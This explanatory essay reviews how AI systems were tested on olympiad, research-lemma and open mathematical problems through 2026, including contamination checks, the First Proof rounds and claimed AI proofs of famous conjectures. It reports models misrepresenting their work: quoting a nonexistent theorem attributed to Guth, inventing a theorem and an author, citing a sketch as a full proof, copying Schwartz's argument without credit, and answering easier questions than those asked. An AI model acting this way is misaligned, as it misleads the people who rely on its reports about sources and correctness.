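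Tuning a system for one contest doesn't always make a clear difference to its score. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that a system with special adaptations scored 535.4 points at the 2026 informatics olympiad, 37 points more than the best student. Without the adaptations, the same system averaged 521.7 over five runs, which ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The adapted run falls within that range, so the adaptations may have added nothing.

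### Recalling a problem, recalling a method, and solving something new

A model can get a problem right because the problem was in its training data. This is called contamination, and it makes a score nearly worthless as a measure of ability. It can happen even when everyone involved believes the problem is unsolved. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several statements from the list of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that number 397 on the list turned out to be a problem from the 2012 selection test for the Chinese IMO team.

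More often, the problem is new but a familiar method solves it. Problem 3 of 2025 was probably like this, since olympiad students learn early to try primes in a divisibility condition. Recalling a method is a real skill, and much research consists of applying a known method to a case nobody had considered. But the method has to fit the case. In one chemistry olympiad question, Gemini 3.5 Flash identified a standard reaction and explained it fluently, then applied the textbook version to a molecule that differed from the textbook's. It put the attached groups in the wrong places and got 0 out of 15 for that part.

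A third possibility is that the model has learned something from practice that is general enough to work on problems no stored method fits unchanged. The algebraic detour on problem 1 might be an example, but without the training data nobody can rule out that it was just another stored method.

The Nvidia experiments show that practice on old problems improves performance on new ones. Twenty of the team's 30 test problems were written for the purpose and had never been published. In the first round of attempts, the original model produced accepted proofs for 5 of the 30 problems, the copy trained by reinforcement learning for 7, and the copy trained to imitate worked examples for 10. After eight rounds, the original had 162 of 210 marks, the reinforcement copy 180 and the imitation copy 165. Each copy also judged its own proofs during the search, so some of the improvement may come from better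 checking. Still, the extra practice clearly did more than help the models memorise particular problems.

A drop in a model's score on new problems measures only the benefit of practice that doesn't carry over to them, though it is usually described as "the part due to practice". If the benefit does carry over, a model could owe nearly its whole score to practice and show no drop.

### Comparing old problems with fresh ones

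The standard test for contamination compares a model's accuracy on problems that were public before its training with its accuracy on fresh problems, which became public afterwards:

gap = accuracy on old problems − accuracy on fresh problems.

A problem is fresh for a model if it appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing written enters its training data, even if the model was released later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, after that year's IMO, but gives a knowledge cutoff of May, so the July problems were fresh for that model. *MathArena* used this sort of comparison and found strong signs of contamination in scores on the 2024 AIME, whose answers are whole numbers.

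Small samples make the gap unreliable. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of 30 old problems and 80 per cent of 30 fresh ones. (The AIME has 30 problems a year, in two papers of 15.) The gap is 10 points. Its standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it, is

√(0.9 × 0.1/30 + 0.8 × 0.2/30) ≈ 0.091,

or about 9 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −8 to +28, so the result is compatible with heavy contamination and with none. After all, the whole difference is 27 right answers against 24. For a 10-point gap to be twice its standard error, each set would need about 100 problems, which is nearly seventeen years of IMO papers.

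The fresh problems may also be harder. To correct for this, one can subtract the drop in human contestants' scores between the same two sets. If a model's score drops by 10 points and students' scores drop by 6, only the remaining 4 points could be due to contamination. This correction assumes that whatever makes a paper harder for students makes it equally harder for a model, and problem 1 of 2025 is a reason to doubt that.

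Testers can partly avoid this difficulty by changing a known problem's numbers, names or wording and seeing whether the model still solves it. A model that has memorised the answer will tend to give the old answer to the new question. The altered problem must be as hard as the original, though, and that isn't always easy to judge. The standard argument for the grid problem uses the fact that 2025 is a perfect square (45 × 45), so changing the number to 2026 might well make the problem harder, even though 2025 looks like a reference to the year.

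Requiring a proof tests a different ability from requiring only an answer. In March 2025 the best models did well on contests like the AIME, which grade only the final number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people grade the models' full proofs for the six problems of that year's US olympiad, shortly after it took place. Nearly every model got less than 5 per cent of the marks, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about a quarter. A model can reach the right number by working out small cases and guessing the pattern, and training that rewards right numbers also rewards these guesses.

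For a few months, *Proof or Bluff?* was good evidence that high contest scores reflected little mathematical ability. But by July two models had each written five complete IMO proofs. Developers had largely fixed the weakness within four months, at least for contest problems, so the paper is no longer good evidence about current models. Its method is still useful for catching guesswork, but it does not catch recall, because a memorised proof earns full marks.

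A score also depends on the grader. During the 2026 contest, Nvidia's checker estimated that its system had about 32 points, and a jury of three models from other companies later gave about the same score. The official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, where the checker and the jury gave credit that the human graders did not. When models both write and grade the proofs, they may overlook the same errors.

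### Physics, chemistry and biology

Olympiads in the other sciences are a further check because their problems involve diagrams, molecules and data. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on thirteen exams from 2023 to 2026, converted into a form that models can read. Language models did most of the grading, following the official marking schemes. On a trial set, the two judge models came within one point of the total that olympiad medallists gave.

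Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.45 out of 30 on the theory paper of the 2025 physics olympiad, where the best student scored 29.2. On the 2023 biology exam it scored 431 out of 453, well above the best student's 395.4. In chemistry it scored 48.95 out of 60, comfortably enough for a gold medal but far below the winner's 57.1.

Those three exams were public before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, and Zhao and colleagues do not call the scores a test on new problems. They identify only one narrow case that comes close. Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2025, about a month before that summer's physics and chemistry exams. The model scored 24.1 in physics, where the gold threshold was 23.4, and 36.71 in chemistry, where it was 36.6. So a model could narrowly reach gold on exams it had almost certainly not seen.

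The 2026 exams make a larger comparison possible, because all fourteen models came out before July of that year. Zhao and colleagues do not calculate the gap, but their scores for the physics olympiad are enough to do so:

| Model | 2025 exam (old), out of 30 | 2026 exam (newer), out of 30 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.45 | 29.75 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.29 | 26.05 | −12.5 |
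| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 25.10 | 29.75 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.08 | 29.75 | −25.6 |

The gap is negative, since all fourteen models did better on the newer physics exam, and the same is true in chemistry. The chance to see an exam in training does not make a model worse at it, so the gap must have another cause. For the 2026 exams, Zhao and colleagues changed the grading procedure and sent the original pictures to models that accept images, whereas in 2025 every model got only text. The newer exams may also have been easier. The comparison shows no sign of contamination, but any of these differences could hide a moderate amount of it.

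Other results from the same study show how easily such details can outweigh a gap in scores. When the models answered one part of a question at a time instead of the whole question at once, their scores rose in all sixteen comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on a Chinese physics exam rose from 242.4 to 302.1 out of 320, or nearly 19 percentage points. Even with nothing changed, repeated runs of Claude Opus 4.7 on the 2026 chemistry exam differed by up to 4.95 marks out of 60, or about 8 percentage points.

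In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested the models on twelve questions from the 2023 and 2025 exams that depend on a figure, both with and without the figure. The models averaged 73 per cent with it and 50 per cent without it. Some of the score without the figure could come from recalling known answers. Some must come from partial credit and lucky guesses, since the biology questions include true-or-false statements. Repeating the experiment with questions published after the models' cutoffs would help to separate recall from partial credit and guessing.

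The models were fairly consistent in where they did badly. They got 78 per cent of the marks in physical chemistry but 35 per cent in stereochemistry, where the answer depends on the exact arrangement of atoms in space. In biology, they got 91 per cent on biochemistry and 64 per cent on interpreting experimental data. The study covers only the theory papers, because the practical half of a science olympiad requires physical work with apparatus.

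### What a fresh paper cannot exclude

Using a new exam rules out recall of the problems, provided that the company reports its model's knowledge cutoff honestly and no close copies existed earlier. The model may still recall the methods, because new contest problems resemble old ones by design. Organisers want problems within a well-prepared student's reach, and only a limited number of methods fit. For example, Nvidia commissioned unpublished test problems from Titu Andreescu, whose olympiad problems have been in print for decades. The problems were new, but they came from a tradition that the model had trained on extensively.

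Text matching can detect a copied problem, but nobody has an equally good way to measure how close a new problem is to the methods in a model's training data. Problems that differ by one word can need different ideas, and problems that look unrelated can be solved with the same trick. A cleaner experiment would remove every use of one method from the training data and then test the model on problems that need it. This may be feasible for a small, obscure lemma, but removing something like the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole holds at least two) would mean removing a large part of mathematics.

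Students also look for resemblances to earlier problems, and their coaches encourage it, but they know far fewer examples and so must often adapt a half-remembered idea. Two models could both score 42 with papers that look exactly the same, even if one found the right method in a very large collection and the other worked out a method it had never seen.

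## Research questions with unpublished answers

Contest organisers make sure that each problem can be solved by a familiar method, but nobody does this for a question that comes up in research. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians put ten such research questions online as a test for AI systems. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that each question arose in a team member's own work, and that the member had answered it but not yet posted the answer anywhere. Most were lemmas, which are minor theorems used to prove a larger one. In *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Howlett (2026) compares them to the small problems a mathematician might give a talented graduate student.

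Daniel Spielman of Yale set a question about networks of n points joined by links. For a number ε between 0 and 1, a set of points S is "ε-light" if the links inside it make up only a small part of the network, meaning that the matrix εL − L_S has no negative eigenvalues. (L is a standard matrix that encodes all the links, and L_S encodes only those inside S.) Spielman asked whether there is a constant c > 0 such that every network has an ε-light set of at least cεn points. When the team tried the question on two commercial models, Gemini ended with a vague account of how a proof might conclude, and ChatGPT replied that it could not answer.

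### What the design controls

The team posted its answers in encrypted form and released the key about a week after the questions. AI systems could search the internet without limit because the answers could not be found there. The rules barred people from contributing mathematical ideas. Each answer was a proof, and the team's own proofs were about five pages or less. Experts had to read the attempts because a question may have several correct proofs and no answer key can list them all.

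The design did not keep the questions completely private. The team chose the ten by trying about twenty questions on commercial models over several weeks. It switched off data sharing for training, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for thirty. In later rounds, the organisers used a service under which the companies kept none of the chats.

### The February trial

The team gave each question to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, the best publicly available models, and got correct answers to only two, the ninth and tenth. Daniel Litt told Howlett that he had expected two or three. Joe Kileel, who set the ninth question, had published a closely related theorem in 2024. Tamara Kolda thought the model's answer to the tenth was better than her own because it needed less computation, but a web search then turned up its main idea in an older paper. Martin Hairer had once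 put a sketch of the proof for his question on his homepage, and GPT-5.2 Pro found the sketch and cited it as though it were a full proof. So although the experts tried to choose questions with no public answer, at least three of the questions had something close to one online.

In several failed attempts, models answered an easier question than the one asked. Paul Nelson had asked for a single function that works in every case, but a model built a different function for each case, which mathematicians already knew how to do. Lauren Williams had asked for a random process that settles into a given pattern of probabilities, and had ruled out processes defined by the formula for that pattern. The models still defined their processes by the formula, using a standard method that works for any formula of this kind.

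OpenAI and Google did better with their own systems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged that at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct. It had initially counted a sixth, on Nelson's question, but withdrew that claim after reading the official commentary. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia seemed to solve six, though experts disagreed about one.

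These totals are hard to compare with the two out of ten for public models. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some questions picked the best of several attempts. The model was also still in training that week. At first it could solve only the ninth and tenth questions, the same two as the public models, and it solved the others later. Some of the difference must be due to a better model and some to a more generous procedure, but nobody can say how much. OpenAI conceded that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. Harvard FAS also reports that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

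### Six out of ten in June

The organisers ran every test themselves in the second round, which is described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Each entrant had to supply a program that took in ten questions and returned ten written solutions within 24 hours, with no human involvement. The program could call only models that were publicly available on 28 May 2026. This rule excluded the unreleased models that had done best in February, but it let other mathematicians repeat any successful attempt.

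Four systems took part. OpenAI entered GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt. Teams from ETH Zurich (with Aarhus University), the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Princeton entered harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have it check and revise its work. Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had produced it. A solution passed if they found it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. The organisers counted a fault as minor if a referee would trust a competent mathematician to repair it and would not need to see the repair.

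ETH Zurich's harness, ProofCouncil, passed six questions, OpenAI and UCLA passed five each, and Princeton, whose run suffered from timeouts, passed one. ProofCouncil returned nothing for question 6 because of server errors at OpenAI. The organisers thought it would plausibly have passed that question, which is presumably why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best result as six or seven.

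Before the test, the contributors wrote down how hard they thought their questions were, often by saying how long the work had taken them.

| Question | Human effort, according to its contributors | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Fairly quick for someone who knows a related proof, perhaps years otherwise | 3 of 4 |
| 3. Discrete probability | Hard to judge | 1 of 4 |
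| 4. Metric geometry | About two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5. Random differential equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6. Lattice theory | Four to five months, for two people | 2 of 3 |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 8. Matroids | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Not too long, once one knows the trick | 3 of 4 |
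| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |

Alexander Wei's scale ranks questions by how long humans take to solve them, and by that measure the sixth question should have been the hardest of the ten. Two systems gave essentially flawless proofs of it. No system made substantial progress on the fourth, which took Larry Guth only a few days' worth of work. Ten questions are too few to prove anything general, and the contributors measured their time loosely, but for research questions, human solving time looks like a poor guide to how hard a question will be for a model.

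The score of six out of ten also doesn't measure the share of research lemmas that AI could prove in June. The organisers had tried the questions on several models beforehand, with a limit of thirty minutes, and no model had solved any of the ten in the final set. A random sample of lemmas would have included easier ones.

The "known answer" to the third question was only partial. Several biased coins, each with probability p of landing heads, are given weights that add up to 1 and then tossed. For which p is the total weight of the heads at least p with probability at least p? The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, could prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting the problem with a conjecture almost forty years old. ProofCouncil missed this connection, but the referees passed its answer, which proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole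 number, and for p = 2/k, where k is at least 6. The second family appears to be new.

### Where the proofs broke down

On the three unsolved questions, the systems often found a sensible approach but failed at the step that made the question hard. On the tenth question, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model both had workable strategies but did not prove the central technical results. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to correct ProofCouncil's attempt.

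ProofCouncil's proof for the eighth question depended on a fact that it attributed to the literature, but one of the works it cited proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees spent a long time on the fact and concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. The question's contributors had predicted this sort of failure. They gave an advanced AI system a 60 to 70 per cent chance of finding the right construction, and a 40 to 50 per cent chance of verifying it properly.

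OpenAI's attempt at Guth's question was worse. It quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth that contains no such statement, and deduced the answer in a few lines. ProofCouncil's answer to this question was more honest because it made clear that the proof was unfinished. It went somewhat beyond the published results, using some of Guth's ideas but not the most novel one.

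A checking loop helps with such errors up to a point. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticises it, over many rounds. Because the critic tends to start agreeing with the writer during a long exchange, the program replaces it every three rounds with a copy that has no memory of the discussion. A fresh critic must also approve the final version. On the tenth question, the old critic accepted a draft seven times, and each time a fresh one rejected it. Yet on the eighth question the fresh critic passed the faulty proof, and on the third the critics rejected every version of an answer that the referees accepted. When Schmitt and colleagues later gave GPT-5.5 Pro the eighth proof by itself, it located the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It identified the gap as serious only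 after it was shown the human solution.

Checking is also expensive. OpenAI's single prompt cost $117 for all ten questions, and ProofCouncil's run cost $3,186. UCLA's harness cost $4,799, about forty times as much as the bare model it was built on, and both passed on the same five questions.

### Proofs without credit

Even when the answer to a question is unpublished, closely related work can be online. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently proved an old conjecture about the shortest strip of paper that can make a Möbius band, and for the second question he rewrote the problem so that nobody could apply his theorem directly. He predicted he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. All three solutions that passed followed his. ProofCouncil's adapted his paper line by line in places, even using the same labels B, T, D and H, without citing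 it. UCLA's did much the same, and cited two older works on the subject but not his.

Abouzaid and colleagues remark that they would have flagged a human author for plagiarism. The missing citation also hides how much of the work is new, which matters for measuring discovery. Someone who did not know Schwartz's paper would have taken these proofs for original solutions to a problem that people had failed to solve for decades. Translating a proof into a new setting is a normal and useful part of research, and Schwartz thought a good graduate student could do it fairly quickly. But it is much closer to recalling a method than an outsider could have guessed from the solutions, and a proof-checking program would have found no errors.

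The organisers found that systems generally did best on questions that resembled published results, but there were exceptions. On the fifth question, about an equation with a random and very irregular force, ProofCouncil combined known tools differently from the human proof and reached a stronger intermediate result. All three referees called its proof essentially flawless. On the ninth question, the three successful systems each found a different description of the same numbers, and none matched the contributors' own. One would not expect this from a model that could only retrieve and adapt a similar proof.

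### Nine out of ten in October

The third round, in October 2026, allowed questions with human proofs as long as twelve pages and deducted marks for wrong answers, so giving no answer scored better than giving a wrong one. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten questions, and that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, at a total cost of $36. At least one system solved each question. Citation had improved less. Reviewers judged the references adequate in four of the ten solutions from GPT-6 Astra and seven of ProofCouncil's.

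A rise from five to seven for OpenAI's bare model is not much evidence by itself. With ten questions in each round, chance would typically move the difference by about two, and the rounds used different questions. ProofCouncil's rise, the longer proofs and the fact that at least one system solved each question strengthen the case for real improvement.

One entrant, which ran on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none of the problems. All of its solutions contained major errors, and the attempt cost about $2,000. DeepSeek V4 Flash, another downloadable model, had scored high enough for gold at that summer's IMO. The comparison is loose because the models and the software around them differed, but it suggests that a system can now score well enough for a medal while remaining well short of the level needed to prove research lemmas.

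UCLA researchers also returned to the June questions with a new system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports ten passes out of ten, with nine complete solutions and one partial answer to the coin question. AI models did the grading, and the organisers had published the human solutions in June. Given how ProofCouncil's critics misjudged the eighth question, these ten passes should count for less than nine passes from human referees.

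### Research questions that a computer can mark

First Proof needs about thirty specialists to check answers to ten questions. Other tests avoid this by asking only for a final number or formula, which a program can check. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of several hundred unpublished problems, is the best known of these tests. Its problems take specialists hours to days, and when it appeared in 2024 the leading models solved fewer than 2 per cent of them.

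Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026) tested models on even harder problems in *Riemann-Bench*. Their company, Surge AI, collected 25 problems from professors, graduate students and former IMO medallists with doctorates, who had often needed weeks to solve them. Two other experts had to solve each problem from scratch before it was included. Seven leading models then tried every problem 100 times, with access to search and programming tools. In April 2026 their success rates ranged from 2 to 6 per cent, whereas models of the same generation had near-perfect scores on the AIME.

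This is the clearest measurement of a gap between contest and research problems, though it doesn't show what caused the gap. Garre and colleagues see a fundamental difference between finding one clever trick and reasoning at length with advanced theory. But their problems were also much harder than the AIME's, and they removed any that were too easy. An average of 6 per cent also doesn't show whether more tries would help. If a model has a 6 per cent chance on every problem, it will almost certainly solve each one at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.94¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998). If it always solves one of 25 problems, solves another half the time and never solves the other 23, the average is the same, but more tries won't help with those 23.

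Garre and colleagues describe in detail one failure that resembles those in First Proof. The problem was to count the objects of a certain algebraic kind that satisfy three conditions. The model switched to an unrelated theory, invented a theorem and an author for it, and calculated an answer of 2²⁹⁹, which was wrong by orders of magnitude.

The gap soon closed on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. Garre and colleagues cite a Google system that later reached 48 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

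| When | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% |
| February 2026 | First Proof, public models | 2 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Riemann-Bench, best model | 6% |
| June 2026 | First Proof, bare model and best harness | 5 and 6 of 10 |
| September 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | 97.6% |
| October 2026 | First Proof, bare model and best harness | 7 and 9 of 10 |

FrontierMath has weaknesses that First Proof lacks. It doesn't require proofs, companies can easily train on similar problems, and OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has access to some of the problems and solutions. These weaknesses don't explain how the same company's model also wrote seven proofs that satisfied specialists in October, on questions nobody outside the project had seen. Results improved on both tests, even though the tests have different faults.

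The sceptics of 2025 were right that a gold medal did not show that a model could answer research questions. Models with medal-level scores mostly failed such questions for at least seven months afterwards. Any sceptics who thought the gap was permanent were wrong, since the best systems had nearly closed it about fifteen months after the medals.

### What the person who set the question had already done

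Abouzaid and colleagues divide mathematical research into choosing questions, developing theories and definitions to approach them, and proving the answers. Their test covers only the last. They point out that Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture only because William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics. In June they wrote that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

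A solver in First Proof also has information that a researcher lacks. In February, the organisers' own prompts told the models that the question had an answer. Four of the ten June questions stated the theorem and asked only for a proof, so a solver could not lose time trying to prove the opposite. Every question also had a proof of a few pages, because the organisers needed answers short enough to grade.

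In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 conjectures that nobody had settled, with a budget of $300 per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other four systems none. GPT-6 Astra does far better on questions with known answers. But Bloom had picked the conjectures partly for their difficulty, and the solutions had to be formal proofs, so the lack of a guaranteed answer is only one possible reason for the low score.

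The seventh question in June is the clearest example of how much the setter contributes. Sucharit Sarkar and two colleagues had defined a new geometric object, built from the ways of pairing up the letters in a string, and the question was whether it can always be shrunk to a point. The mathematicians spent two or three hours trying to prove a property that would have suggested it can, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four AI systems found counterexamples too. But the question gave them the definition, and Sarkar had written beforehand that the definition was the novel part and that the object's properties were fairly easy to work out once one understood it.

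## Open problems solved by AI in 2026

Every question in First Proof already had a written proof of a few pages. An open problem's statement may be false, and even if it is true, proving it may need methods that nobody has invented. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the first somewhat famous open problem a language model resolved was Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced the disproof on 20 May 2026, and much bigger results followed within six months.

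| Date in 2026 | Result | System |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false | Unreleased OpenAI model |
| 19 July | The Jacobian conjecture is false | Claude Fable 5 |
| 1 August | Ten results, including the first non-sofic group | Internal version of OpenAI's Astra |
| 8 September | Solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down | Unreleased OpenAI model |
| 6 October | Full or partial answers to 372 problems | Unreleased OpenAI model |
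| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Claude, working with Levent Alpöge |
| 23 November | Valiant's conjecture (VP ≠ VNP) is true | Anthropic and OpenAI, in separate proofs |

### From a single counterexample to 372 problems

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that if a map built from polynomials stretches volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. A counterexample is hard to find but fairly easy to check. Anyone with algebra software can compute the stretching factor and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place.

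OpenAI's August results were more varied. The company chose problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least ten years, according to its paper *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. One problem concerned groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo. A group is sofic if shuffles of finite sets can imitate it as closely as one likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and nobody knew whether every group is sofic until OpenAI's model constructed one that isn't. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI published 249 pages of manuscripts and complete Lean proofs of all ten results.

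In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. According to a Scientific American report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that almost all the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt. The Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier had taken about 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars.

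Researchers outside the companies have also got results from models that anyone can pay to use. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, a combination computer scientists had sought for decades. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas. They then checked and simplified the argument.

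### Who solved the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's model proved that it need not. Scientific American explained that on rare occasions the equations "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some points. OpenAI had the proof checked in Lean.

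Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted related results he had obtained with Alpöge. They had built on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). By Buckmaster's account, as summarised by Willison, he and Alpöge had worked for almost a year, with heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, before a breakthrough on 15 August. Quanta Magazine describes one result from that month as a proof that the Euler equation, which describes a fluid without friction, can also break down. Buckmaster says that rumours then spread, and that the two contacted OpenAI and learned that a team there was working on a related problem with a similar approach.

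Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the proof after learning which method he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI denied it, and the public record does not show who is right. Part of the difficulty of an open problem is choosing a method without knowing whether it will work. A team that has heard that a method worked on a neighbouring problem has a valuable hint, much like an olympiad contestant who knows that a short solution exists. If OpenAI had such a hint, the model's achievement would be less independent, though the model would still have had to find the proof.

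OpenAI's model produced the first proof of breakdown. On 20 November the mathematicians Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had worked with several models, announced a stronger proof, which is the strongest so far.

In August, OpenAI had written that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work. Its staff took responsibility for the correctness of the ten proofs but credited the arguments to the model. This settles how to divide credit between the model and the people who ran it, but not how much credit earlier mathematicians deserve. The same problem arose in First Proof, where systems copied Richard Schwartz's argument without naming him. In the October announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better citations in future releases.

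### What the October theorem on the zeta function says

The theorem in the October release that is closest to the Riemann hypothesis also makes a good introduction to it. For numbers s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The same function can be written as a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime number p, so it contains information about the primes. Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis says that each of these other points has a real part of exactly 1/2.

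Each of these zeros adds an oscillation to the count of primes below x. For a zero with real part β, the oscillation is roughly x to the power β in size. The zeros with the largest real parts therefore limit how far the true count can differ from the standard estimate. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin region that narrows towards the edge of the strip, so they could not exclude real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

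OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the line at 1/2, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and a quarter of the strip is empty. The theorem also limits the error in estimates of how many primes lie below a number x. For x = 10²⁴, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem limits the error to about x^(7/8) = 10²¹, or 5 per cent of the total. The full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about x^(1/2) = 10¹², or roughly one part in 20 billion.

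The 199-page proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the theorem "a very strong intermediate result that no one ever imagined would be proved" without the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded the theorem six weeks later.

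### Which ideas were new

The method behind the 7/8 theorem was mostly familiar. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after one removes multiples of primes, but describes its main contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. Leech and colleagues, quoting a commentator, rated its originality as "nothing much", but added a question mark. If that verdict is right, a combination of known methods produced a result that experts had thought out of reach.

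Aaronson's description of the November proofs of Valiant's conjecture suggests another mixture of old and new. The conjecture compares two ways of computing a single number from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of an n × n table needs a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that this is not true of the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about

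exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c·(log n)^(1/3))

steps for some constant c > 0. The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so the cost eventually exceeds every fixed power. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and is therefore slightly weaker, but it also suffices.

Both proofs appear to compress a supposed short computation in a way that Aaronson calls highly nontrivial. They finish by using diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book", to construct something that differs from every item in a list. Neither uses geometric complexity theory, a research programme that Ketan Mulmuley started to answer a closely related question. The model's approach was more direct than the one specialists had spent years preparing.

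Progress on the problem had also come in stages. In August OpenAI's model proved that a certain kind of formula for the permanent needs a length of order n⁴/log n, and the October collection contains another bound, of order n³, for rewriting a permanent as a determinant. These bounds measure slightly different things, but both grow no faster than a fixed power of n, so neither would have settled the conjecture.

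The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the best candidate for a new concept. Imagine a puzzle with many variables and many rules, where each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture says that it is computationally intractable, in a precise sense, to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read the manuscript on the night it came out. Her messages appear in her husband's post, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built recursively, and that it is neither of the two codes specialists would have expected. (A code here is a way to write a value as a long string so that reading a few symbols reveals most errors.)

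Moshkovitz also found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without help from AI, and she thought a proof with a more natural code might still exist. The strange code may therefore be a useful invention or a clumsy substitute for something simpler. Her report is still hard to reconcile with the view that a model can only rearrange published methods.

Nobody can yet say which of these descriptions fits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams quotes Terence Tao as saying in March 2026 that a proof would surely need "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between areas of mathematics. If Tao was right, the proof must contain one or the other. But Williams writes that it is too long and rough for anyone to tell whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

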